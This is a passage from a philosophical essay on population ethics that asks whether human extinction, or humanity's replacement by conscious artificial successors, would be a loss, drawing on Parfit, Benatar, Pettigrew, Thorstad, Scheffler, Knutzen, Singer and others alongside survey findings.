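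*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development are utilitarians of this kind, or lean that way, and warns that they might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. The total view permits that trade in principle, but it also gives its supporters a strong reason to be careful. If the successors turned out to feel nothing, all 10¹⁷ lives' worth of welfare would be lost, so even a 1% chance of this mistake means an expected loss of 10¹⁵ lives' worth. A utilitarian unsure whether machines could be conscious should therefore be alarmed by the prospect of an early handover.

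### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. If humanity ends, the people who would have lived those 10¹⁷ lives will never exist, so on this view final extinction is worse only for the people who die in it. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that we have no duty to keep the species going, and that nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to be childless. He later summed up his position by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Contractualists, who judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, can reach a similar conclusion.

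The usual reply appeals to the non-identity problem. Burning coal seems wrong even though it leaves no particular future person worse off. If that is right, we cannot excuse extinction merely because nobody is left to be worse off.

But this reply does not show that extinction is a loss. There will be people in the future whether or not we burn the coal, and the choice affects how well they live. Someone could think that we should prefer a happier population if there will be one anyway, but deny that we have any reason to ensure there is one. This position is reasonable, though it may dismay those who want humans to survive. Anyone who holds it will see no loss in an empty future, and would choose a happier artificial future over a human one of the same size.

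Narveson's neutrality also raises a logical difficulty, which the philosopher John Broome has explored at length. Suppose a couple could have no child, a daughter with a fairly good life, or the same daughter with a wonderful life. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, and this means that the world stays exactly as good, then both worlds with a daughter are as good as the childless world, and therefore as good as each other. But the world where she has a wonderful life is plainly better than the one where her life is only fairly good.

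To escape this, a person-affecting theorist can say that a world with the child and a world without her cannot be ranked. But then the theorist can no longer say that an empty future is just as good as a happy one, only that neither is better. This makes the view much less reassuring about extinction.

Most people don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They cared about average welfare as well as the total, and even preferred to add suffering people to a more miserable world because this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total. Intuitions that shift like this are weak evidence for any theory, but they suggest that Narveson can't simply claim that common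 sense is on his side.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar goes further than Narveson. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, however well the life goes. He bases this on a difference between pain and pleasure.

| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
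| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that it is better never to exist. Never existing avoids pain, which is a clear advantage, and he sees no disadvantage in the absence of pleasure, because nobody is there to go without it. Since this holds for every possible person, he concludes that it would be better if there were no more people. He would accept only a voluntary end to humanity, with no killing.

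Benatar defends the asymmetry by pointing to things most of us already believe. We think a couple should not conceive a child who would live in agony, but we don't think they wrong anybody by failing to conceive a happy one. We feel sorry for the suffering inhabitants of a distant country, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Critics object to the right-hand column of the table. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, perhaps the absence of pleasure can be bad when nobody exists to miss it. And if an absence matters only when it matters to someone, then neither absence is good or bad. Either way, pain and pleasure are treated alike, and the pleasures of a life can outweigh its pains. The beliefs that Benatar relies on can also be explained in other ways. We may have a stronger duty to avoid causing misery than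 to create joy, which would explain our beliefs about the two couples without implying that a happy child would be better off unborn.

Taken strictly, the asymmetry implies that a life of pure delight except for a single pinprick would still be a harm to the person who lived it. Benatar accepts this, though he thinks the harm would be tiny. He also argues separately that real lives are much worse than we tend to believe. This second argument may be more troubling, since it does not depend on the asymmetry.

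Benatar's view does not support successionism. If he is right, building an artificial mind that can feel pain harms it, just as conceiving a child harms the child. If engineers built minds that felt pleasure but no pain, he would not think this harmed them, but he would also see nothing bad in leaving them unbuilt.

### The risk of a miserable future

A very long future might be a very bad one. Pettigrew considers four possibilities: a long happy future, a middling one, the end of humanity within a century, and a long miserable future in which, for example, an oligarchy enslaves almost everyone. He then imagines two charities. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity, and the Happy Future Fund works for a long happy future.

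Suppose a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of early extinction by six tiny units. Three of these are added to the probability of the long happy future and two to that of the middling one. The last is added to the probability of the long miserable future, because attempts to make the future both long and happy may succeed only in making it long. Pettigrew compares this with research in which virologists make viruses more dangerous to prepare treatments, and so risk releasing them.

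In expected utility theory, the value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the happy, middling and early-extinction futures are worth *w*, *v* and *u*, and the miserable one is worth −*t*, the donation is better than doing nothing whenever 3*w* + 2*v* is greater than 6*u* + *t*. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to assume that this inequality holds. It would fail if the worst misery were much more intense than the greatest happiness, as some people believe, and then giving to the Quiet End Foundation might be better even under expected utility theory.

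His main argument is that expected utility theory is wrong because it ignores people's attitudes to risk. A birdwatcher called Sheila gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She would see 50 on average at the second reserve, so according to the theory she should go there, but choosing the certain 49 hardly seems irrational.

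Pettigrew prefers a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets a cautious person give more weight to bad outcomes. In one simple version, Sheila starts with the value of the worst result and adds any possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. The second reserve then scores 0 + 0.25 × 100, or 25, so she should choose the first.

The same cautious method can make extinction look better than survival. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, and that if humanity survives there is a 60% chance of a happy future worth 100 and a 40% chance of a miserable one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 20, but the cautious method values it at −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, which is worse than extinction. Survival ranks higher again if the chance of misery falls below about 29%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, so it is hard to put much trust in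 the result.

Pettigrew adds that a moral decision should reflect how everyone it affects feels about risk, giving extra weight to the cautious. Even a donor who is willing to take risks might then have to support the Quiet End Foundation. He expects many readers to find this conclusion troubling and looks for ways to resist it.

One could keep expected utility theory and regard Sheila's caution as a mistake. It also seems possible to escape the argument by choosing a different charity. An organisation that worked to prevent permanent tyranny might make the miserable future less likely without making extinction more likely, and a cautious donor should then prefer it to both of Pettigrew's charities. Buchak has drawn a much less gloomy conclusion from the theory behind Pettigrew's argument. According to Pettigrew, she argues that if we must spend money either on reducing the chance of extinction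 or on the health of people alive now, we should reduce the chance of extinction.

If Pettigrew's argument works, it supports an end to humanity with no successors. A quiet end appeals to a cautious person because nothing can go wrong afterwards. Artificial successors would bring back the possibility of a billion years of misery, and we know much less about what could make a machine miserable than about what makes us miserable.

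### If the future would probably be short anyway

The figure of 10¹⁷ lives is based on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe extinction is likely are not justified in making this assumption. Many of them make it anyway. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and also thinks the future is immensely valuable.

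Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and in each century there is the same risk, *r*, that humanity ends. We have a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving this one and the next, and so on. Adding up the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it gives

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

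If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. With 10 billion lives in each, that is 40 billion lives instead of 10¹⁷. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected future is worth 999 centuries, or about 10¹³ lives.

At a risk of 20%, Parfit's comparison can reverse. Suppose the 80 million survivors of the 99% war stay at that number for some time and then return to 10 billion. If this takes one century, the step from 99% to 100% is still much greater on the total view. If it takes more than about three centuries, another disaster will probably kill them all before they recover, and the step from peace to 99% becomes greater. The deaths of people alive today also matter far more in this calculation, because the 4 billion lives' worth of time they would lose is negligible beside 10¹⁷ lives but is a tenth of 40 billion.

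Thorstad's main conclusion is that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries, is worth *fv*. The cut raises our chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, since we get this century and the expected value of those that follow. Multiplying the two gives *fv*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical, and this is true whether we cut it from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

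The result holds under some more generous assumptions. Even if the value of each century grew with the square of its distance from us, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth only about four and a half times the present century. At a risk of 0.2%, the same proportional cut would be worth nearly 50,000 times the present century. So the optimists have more reason than the pessimists to think prevention overwhelmingly important.

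Pessimists can restore the astronomical figures by supposing that we live in what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, and that the risk will fall once we learn to handle dangerous technology. If the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the expected future is worth about 5,100 centuries. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that the risk will fall like this.

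He may be right, but uncertainty about the risk considerably increases the expected future. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it is really 0.1%. The expected future is then worth about 103 centuries, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case in which the risk is 0.1%. The figure stays near four only if we are very confident that the danger will never pass.

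In Thorstad's model, if machines were hardier than we are and faced a risk of 0.1% a century instead of 20%, their expected future would be about 250 times as long as ours. On the total view, this would count heavily in their favour, even if their lives were no happier. We don't yet know whether they would be hardier. They might not need food or a mild climate, but they could still fight wars, and a shared flaw could destroy them all at once.

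### What surveys have found

Parfit was right about how most people would answer his question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of it to members of the British and American public, students at Oxford, and people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In this version, the lesser catastrophe killed 80% of the population instead of Parfit's 99%, to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

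Other participants answered a modified version of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version included a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future that was better than today in every conceivable way, unless it went extinct.

| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
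|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Each percentage is the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. All the increases among the general public were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample, which narrowly missed the usual threshold.

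Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term. The zebra and British sterility results fit this well, because most people react less strongly to the death of zebras or to childlessness than to mass killing. But even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about three-fifths of the Americans still chose the step from no catastrophe to 80%. Some of them may have thought about the future and decided that it mattered less than the deaths. In an earlier survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. That is closer to Narveson's neutrality than the results of Caviola and colleagues suggest.

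The version with the wonderful future produced the largest effect. It told participants that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, as well as happy lives, so we can't tell which of these changed their minds. The difference matters for replacement because artificial successors might preserve our knowledge and culture, or they might have happy lives without taking any interest in either.

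In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 579 people in two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good or bad. Across the samples, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 6% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The study did not repeat Parfit's comparison.

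On average, participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad, though a painful one would be worse. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. So most people do not seem to hold a pure equivalence view. They appear to see being extinct as a real loss, but a smaller one than the deaths of billions.

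They also do not reason about extinction as Pettigrew's donor does. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. Coleman and colleagues briefly taught some participants to multiply probabilities by stakes, but this did not change how highly they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness.

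None of these researchers asked people to compare an empty future with one full of artificial minds, so we don't know how many would think a successor made up for the loss. Philosophers' opinions are even harder to establish. Torres advertised a survey of about 50 questions through Daily Nous but does not appear to have published the results. One reader complained that the survey's statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" was ambiguous. It could mean that an empty world would be good in itself, or that it would be better than a world with people. Knutsson would have to reject the first claim and accept the second.

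## What would be lost besides the welfare of future people

Adding up welfare seems to miss something about extinction. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not. Several philosophers have therefore looked for other losses, whether to the people alive before the end, to the dead, or to human history as a whole. These losses could occur even if artificial successors lived happily.

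### Living without a posterity

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about threats to humanity's long-term future. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, it never fully explains why humanity's disappearance should matter to people alive now. Scheffler (2012) had already offered an explanation in *The Afterlife*. He asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. We would be dismayed, and much of what we do would seem less worth doing. Few of us would be indifferent because we wouldn't be there to see it, or would weigh the end of love and art against the end of torture before deciding whether to be sorry.

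A cancer researcher, for example, may be working towards a cure that is decades away and would mainly benefit people not yet born. She can work cheerfully even though she will die before the cure arrives, but she could hardly do so if everyone else were about to die too. Campaigners and engineers are often in the same position. Many people would also no longer want children if they expected everyone to die soon.

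The asteroid also kills people we love, so our dismay at it doesn't show that we mind the end of humanity as such. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but apathy spreads so far that the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler supposes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death.

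Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe, but we would if nobody new were going to be born. Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we rely on it more for our sense that what we do is worthwhile.

Scheffler finds it incredible that the last generation would face the end calmly if well-programmed robots looked after them. This is his answer to the cynic who might say that they would worry only about who was going to care for them. If he is right, machines that merely serve us would be no substitute for future generations.

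The conjecture is still a guess about psychology, supported by a novel and by our sense of how we would react. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought people would still care about whatever they value for its own sake, such as music. Scheffler himself expects friendship and relief from pain to keep mattering, but is unsure about scholarship. The conjecture is most convincing for work like cancer research, whose benefits mostly lie in the future.

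Another difficulty is that humanity will end eventually anyway. The philosopher Mark Johnston compared a world in which each generation's activities get their value from the next to a Ponzi scheme, because the last generation's activities would have no value, and so neither would those of any generation before it. Scheffler recalls the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. Scheffler suggests that we need humanity to last only for a long and indefinite time after us, perhaps because we cannot grasp billions of years. This describes our attitude without justifying it. But a cure for cancer that saved people for a thousand years would have been well worth finding even if humanity then died out, so Johnston's comparison doesn't threaten work of that kind.

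Scheffler thinks something would be lost even if extinction came without warning and nobody had time to despair. Suppose a powerful being offered the people of the infertile world a choice between real future generations and a drug that made them believe there would be some. They would not think these equally good, which suggests that they take the value of their activities to depend on the future itself and not on their beliefs about it. On this view, a researcher who died the day before an unforeseen catastrophe would have accomplished less than she thought.

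In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons could restore our confidence. He thinks it might console us, depending on what the new beings were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, partly because we want a personal connection with the future. He compares a future that includes people who remember us or belong to our communities to a party we had to leave early, and a future without them to a gathering of strangers. His new species appears suddenly, so machines that had grown up among us and spoke our languages would be less like strangers than it would, although they would have no use for a cure for cancer.

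In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reason to care about the people who will come after us. We have an interest in their existence, because our own activities depend on it. We love humanity. We value many things that only they can keep going. We also have a kind of reciprocal relationship with them, since they depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for part of the value of what we do. Artificial successors could give us three of these kinds of reason, to the extent that they continued what we care about. Love of humanity is harder to transfer to them, because someone who loves humanity wants more than the continuation of its work.

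Scheffler's claims are mainly about people who don't expect to survive their own deaths. Those who do may find the end of humanity less threatening, although it would make cancer research pointless for them too. He thinks their belief may be dangerous, since it could make preventing extinction seem less urgent.

### Work that humanity has not finished

Jonathan Schell, writing about nuclear war in the 1980s, said that if our species destroyed itself it would be "a death in the cradle". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had made a similar point in 1978. He thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped with some of its long endeavours incomplete, even though he did not think we had any duty to create happy people.

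Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, turns Bennett's remark into an argument that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off valuable projects that we have already begun and could take further. These projects have a goal that people can get closer to and perhaps reach. Science is an example, because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art may be worth continuing, but it probably has no such goal, since painters aren't working towards a final painting.

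An unfinished project gives humanity a reason to continue only if its goal is worth reaching for its own sake. A project to count every grain of sand on Earth would remain unfinished if humanity died out, but that would be no cause for regret. Knutzen also excludes most moral goals. We ought to ensure that nobody goes hungry, but this is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason to ensure that people exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

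Knutzen separates meaning from welfare by imagining scientific progress that makes future people no better off. He thinks it would still be meaningful for them to discover a single theory of all the physical forces. He also compares a long future in which culture barely develops with a shorter one in which humanity fulfils its potential. If people are equally well off on average in both, the longer future contains more welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

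It can seem doubtful that an activity could have meaning without contributing to anyone's welfare. Knutzen himself raises the case of people who hold lights in a chain, making a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. If they get nothing out of it, the pattern seems pointless, and perhaps scientific progress would be equally pointless if it benefited no one. He replies that scientists pursue a goal they understand and care about, and share in an achievement none of them could manage alone. This distinguishes science from the lights, but it relies partly on what scientists get from their work.

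Masny (2025) argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. There is some strain in the comparison, since a woman who brings up her children well and dies with a half-written book has not obviously led a less meaningful life than a neighbour who finished his. Knutzen also quotes Susan Wolf's remark that once a life is meaningful enough, a person may have no selfish reason to want more meaning in it. If the same is true of history, human history may already be meaningful enough.

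The argument is also limited, as Knutzen accepts, because it would give us no further reason to survive if we completed every worthwhile project of this kind. He therefore offers it as one part of an explanation of why extinction would be bad.

Of the losses in this debate, unfinished science is the one that artificial successors could most easily prevent. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they don't live to see. It doesn't matter which particular people run. He has human runners in mind, but machines that learned physics from us and then completed it would seem to be on the same team. Machines that destroyed our laboratories and rediscovered everything would not, even if they arrived at the same theory.

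### What the living owe the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that letting humanity die out would wrong the dead. Earlier generations gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for the good of posterity, and their sacrifices would be less worthwhile if we brought posterity to an end. This argument challenges views on which a unanimous choice to die out could not be wrong because it would wrong nobody.

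Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is Jeff, who needs a new liver through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most of us feel that Jeff wronged Michael by wasting his gift. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond duty, reasonably expecting it to let another person achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

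In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard leave it unclear when a sacrifice has yielded its full benefits, and that their argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. In one of her examples, a man gives his neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, but they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they betray no trust, because they never agreed to his plan, and that we likewise have no agreement with our ancestors.

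Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray his trust but may be justified in doing so, since giving up a kitchen they badly want might be too much to ask. They think a benefactor trusts us to respond to moral reasons, whatever he may have hoped for. They argue that good future lives would make past sacrifices more worthwhile, so we owe it to the dead to let those lives happen. This argument doesn't rely on a duty to create happy people for those people's sake.

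The argument from our ancestors' sacrifices is stronger as a case against wasting what we have inherited than as a case for a duty to keep having children. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that a gift cannot oblige the recipient to make a greater sacrifice than the giver made, and many people would find bringing up a child they didn't want a very great sacrifice. Also, most of our ancestors' sacrifices were for their own families or countries rather than for a distant future.

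A successor might make those sacrifices worthwhile. A doctor who died treating cholera in the 1850s to protect later generations would probably have been horrified to learn that machines would one day inherit the world. But if her hopes don't determine what we owe her, and machines achieved more good than humans could with the civilisation she helped to save, the argument may favour the machines. Kaczmarek and Beard could reply that she made her sacrifice for human beings in particular. They would then have to explain why this part of her intention matters when the neighbour's wishes about the money do not.

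The German philosopher Günther Anders, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, feared a different loss to the dead. If humanity destroyed itself, nobody would remember those who had lived before, and he thought this would amount to a second death for all of them, as if they had never existed.

Taken literally, this is false. Nothing that happens now can change the fact that Cleopatra lived. Most of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived have also been forgotten already, so their second death came long ago. Yet Scheffler observes that many people feel that being forgotten is what it really means to be gone, and that the bereaved often feel bound to remember. He does not think this attitude rests on a mistake, since a person can know that death is final and still care about being remembered for a while.

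Machines could keep records far better than we do. They might preserve every letter, photograph and medical file without ever neglecting any of them. But a daughter who remembers her father does more than store facts about him, because she also misses him. If the second death is the end of that kind of remembering, an archive would not prevent it unless someone in the future cared about the people in it.

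### The only moral agents

The German philosopher Hans Jonas held that humanity's first duty is to ensure that it continues to exist. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do, so if we vanished, nobody would be left who could have a duty. He concludes that we must never act in a way that destroys the possibility of genuine human life in the future.

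It is not obvious why an absence of responsible beings would be bad. An empty world contains no duties, so none are broken. A fire brigade is valuable where there are fires, but that gives us no reason to start a fire. Jonas's answer relies on the controversial metaphysical claim that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, so it is better for the world to contain beings with that capacity than not.

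Ord argues that if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, we may be the only moral agents that will ever exist, meaning the only beings able to choose something because it is right. Without us, events would still be good or bad for any animals that could suffer, but nobody would ever again try to make things better. This explains the value of moral agents better than Jonas does, because it identifies what they can do with their agency. It also makes their value depend on how they behave. Moral agents can choose to do wrong, and a universe ruled by torturers might be worse than one without anybody.

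On Ord's argument, our importance depends on our being alone. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014), Guy Kahane argues that how significant something is depends on how much value it has compared with everything else. Its size is irrelevant, although people often feel insignificant because the universe is so large. We are immensely significant if human life has value and the rest of the universe contains nothing of value, but not if the galaxies are full of beings as good as we are.

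This notion of significance is a poor guide to what we should want. Anyone who wanted to be cosmically significant would have to hope that there were no wise and happy aliens, which seems petty and callous. Human extinction would also be just as bad for us if those aliens existed. The loss of the last moral agents is what matters here, and any surviving species of moral agents could prevent it.

Artificial successors could also prevent this loss, if they could act for moral reasons. Jonas speaks of human life, but his argument is about the capacity for responsibility. A machine that follows good rules because its makers gave it no alternative might behave impeccably without that capacity. Once successors that did have it existed, we would no longer be the only valuable thing around. This would reduce our significance in Kahane's sense even if no human died, though few people would call that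 a loss.

### Whether it matters when the end comes

According to Scheffler's summary of *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman argues that humans will die out some day in any case, and that from an impersonal point of view it makes no difference whether this happens sooner or later. To take an impersonal point of view is to consider history as a whole, without favouring the part of it in which one lives.

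Anyone who thinks that happy lives make the world better will reject Lenman's claim, because a later end would mean more happy lives. The claim is more plausible to people who don't think this. A long symphony isn't better than a short one just because it is longer, and perhaps it is enough that the universe contained love, music and responsible beings for some of its history.

Knutzen's argument, however, gives an impersonal reason to prefer a later end, because humanity might leave its science unfinished if it died out in the next century but complete it if it lasted another hundred thousand years. This doesn't refute Lenman about art or family life, which are never complete, but it does suggest that his claim is too general.

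Lenman also thinks we have good reasons to prefer that humanity end later rather than sooner, though other considerations can outweigh them. These reasons are "generation-centred", meaning they come from our own place in history. We have children and unfinished institutions, and people in the year 3000 will have theirs. Although some generation must be the last, each can reasonably want not to be.

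Defenders of replacement could therefore argue that if some generation has to be the last, it might be better off with artificial successors than with none. Shiller's final humans, who have artificial offspring for company, could still write books for someone to read. On Lenman's view, we would then have little impersonal reason to object to a gentle replacement, but we could object on our own behalf if it happened in our time.

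### Three successors compared

Imagine three groups of possible successors. All are conscious, live as well as humans would have, and take over without violence. The scientists continue our research and keep our standards of evidence, but they have no parents or children and no interest in our customs. The archivists remember us in great detail and study us as historians study the Hittites, but they share none of our aims. The strangers know nothing about us and care about nothing we cared about, including right and wrong.

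| Would it prevent this loss? | Scientists | Archivists | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for posterity loses its point | For research they can use | Only for work meant as a record | No |
| The future becomes a gathering of strangers | In part | In part | No |
| Science stays unfinished | Yes | No | No |
| Past sacrifices come to less | Yes, if machines count as posterity | Yes, if machines count as posterity | Yes, if machines count as posterity |
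| The dead die a second time | For a few famous researchers | Yes, if they care about us | No |
| No moral agents remain | If they act for moral reasons | Doubtful | No |
| Family life and customs end | No | No | No |

The three are equally good in terms of welfare, so if total welfare were all that mattered, we should have no preference between them. But most of us would choose the scientists or the archivists over the strangers, which is some evidence that at least one of these other losses is real.

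The fourth row is the exception. Kaczmarek and Beard judge a sacrifice by how much good came of it, so even the strangers could make the cholera doctor's death worthwhile, provided that her work helped make their good lives possible. I find it hard to believe that she would have no complaint if she were followed only by a happy population to whom she and everything she loved meant nothing. This seems to me a reason to doubt that what we owe the dead depends only on the amount of good that follows.

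The scientists do best on Knutzen's argument, but few people take part in science, and these successors would abandon what nearly everyone does. Most people who fear for the future think first of their children and grandchildren, and later, if at all, of completing a theory of the physical forces. None of the three successors would continue family life. A fourth kind might bring up its young, tell them our stories and argue about justice, as well as finish our physics. If anything were still lost, it would be something particular to humanity that no successor could inherit.

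Most of these losses could occur even if humanity had human descendants. Kaczmarek and Beard quote a case from Johann Frick in which each generation of humans dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but without traditions, history or bonds between parents and children. Nobody could finish what an earlier generation had begun, or remember anyone who had lived before.

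## Whether humans can be replaced without loss

The second premise of the argument for replacement is that it does not matter in itself who lives the valuable lives. Philosophers have argued over a very similar claim for decades, mostly about farm animals, because a farmer who kills a happy pig usually breeds another.

### Killing one animal and creating another

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be hardly any pigs if people did not eat them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, calls this the replaceability argument. When a farmer kills an animal, the world loses the pleasure that animal would have had. According to the argument, the farmer can make up for this loss by breeding another animal that would not otherwise have existed and whose life is just as pleasant.

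This reasoning depends on the total view, since on a person-affecting view the new pig doesn't count in the farmer's favour. Singer says that on the total view animals are like receptacles, and it doesn't matter if one breaks so long as its contents can go into another without spilling. He warns against taking the comparison too literally, because pleasure can't exist apart from someone who feels it. But the total view does make welfare fungible, and so makes the beings who enjoy it exchangeable too.

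Singer raises several difficulties for meat-eaters who rely on the argument. It can't justify factory farming, because the animals' lives there are hardly worth having. If it is good to create happy lives, the argument may also imply that we should remove nearly all humans and fill the Earth with small, happy animals, which need less room. And if the argument applies to pigs, it must also apply to humans with similar minds. It would then allow parents to order a clone of each child, altered so that it never developed mentally beyond infancy, keep it contented, and have it painlessly killed when the child needed a new heart.

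The argument about small animals has the same form as Shiller's argument about resources, with mice in place of machines. Shiller could fairly reply that artificial minds might have love and knowledge, which mice lack. But then successors would need to have such goods in their lives as well as use few resources.

According to the teaching notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, the philosopher Tom Regan objected that utilitarianism sees individuals "merely as replaceable receptacles of value". One of his examples is a nephew who kills his rich, disagreeable aunt and gives some of her money to a children's hospital. Utilitarians may have to approve of the killing if the donation does enough good.

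Regan held that every "subject-of-a-life", roughly a being with desires, memories and a welfare of its own, has inherent value that does not depend on how happy it is. In the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), he writes that we may never treat such individuals as resources, and that no total of benefits to others can justify deliberately harming one of them. Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, agrees that some animals have rights but thinks Regan's position has consequences that no reasonable person could accept.

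Even if Regan is right, his principle limits only what we may do to individuals who exist. A farmer who let his pigs die of old age and then gave their field to happier animals would not have harmed any subject-of-a-life.

### From an animal to a person

Suppose a surgeon could painlessly kill a man in his sleep and so cause a slightly happier man to exist. The victim has no friends or relatives, and nobody will ever find out. On the total view this would be an improvement, but most of us think it would be murder and that the second man's happiness would do nothing to excuse it.

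Singer looked for a utilitarian way to say this. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), he once suggested applying the total view only to beings that are not self-aware, but later dropped the idea. In *Taking Life* he appeals to preferences instead. The sleeping man wants to finish his studies, have children or simply go on living, and killing him thwarts those desires. An animal with no idea of itself as existing over time has no such desires. If someone killed it in its sleep and replaced it with another, then from the animals' point of view this would be no different from one animal falling asleep and waking up. Singer therefore treats such animals, but not persons, as replaceable.

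It is hard to say which animals these are. A reply printed with Singer's chapter points out that even a cow walking towards greener grass wants something she can get only by staying alive.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw a more serious problem. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created for the purpose? Singer answers that we gain nothing by creating a preference just to satisfy it. We don't, for example, make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compares a new preference to a debit in a ledger that is cancelled when the preference is satisfied.

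Nobody satisfies all their preferences, so on this account even a wonderful life has slightly negative value overall, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on preferences. He imagines a universe without any feeling and another in which several billion people love, work and make music but die with some desires unmet, and it seems obvious to him that the second is better.

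McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition undoes Singer's defence. If the goodness of a life can outweigh the desires its owner will never satisfy, then the goodness of several new lives can outweigh one person's desire to go on living. Singer could insist that no amount of goodness outweighs a frustrated preference, but then it would be wrong to have children. McMahan also thinks the ledger misrepresents desires. We begin life without desires, and if each new desire were only a lack to be filled, nobody's life could be better than neutral.

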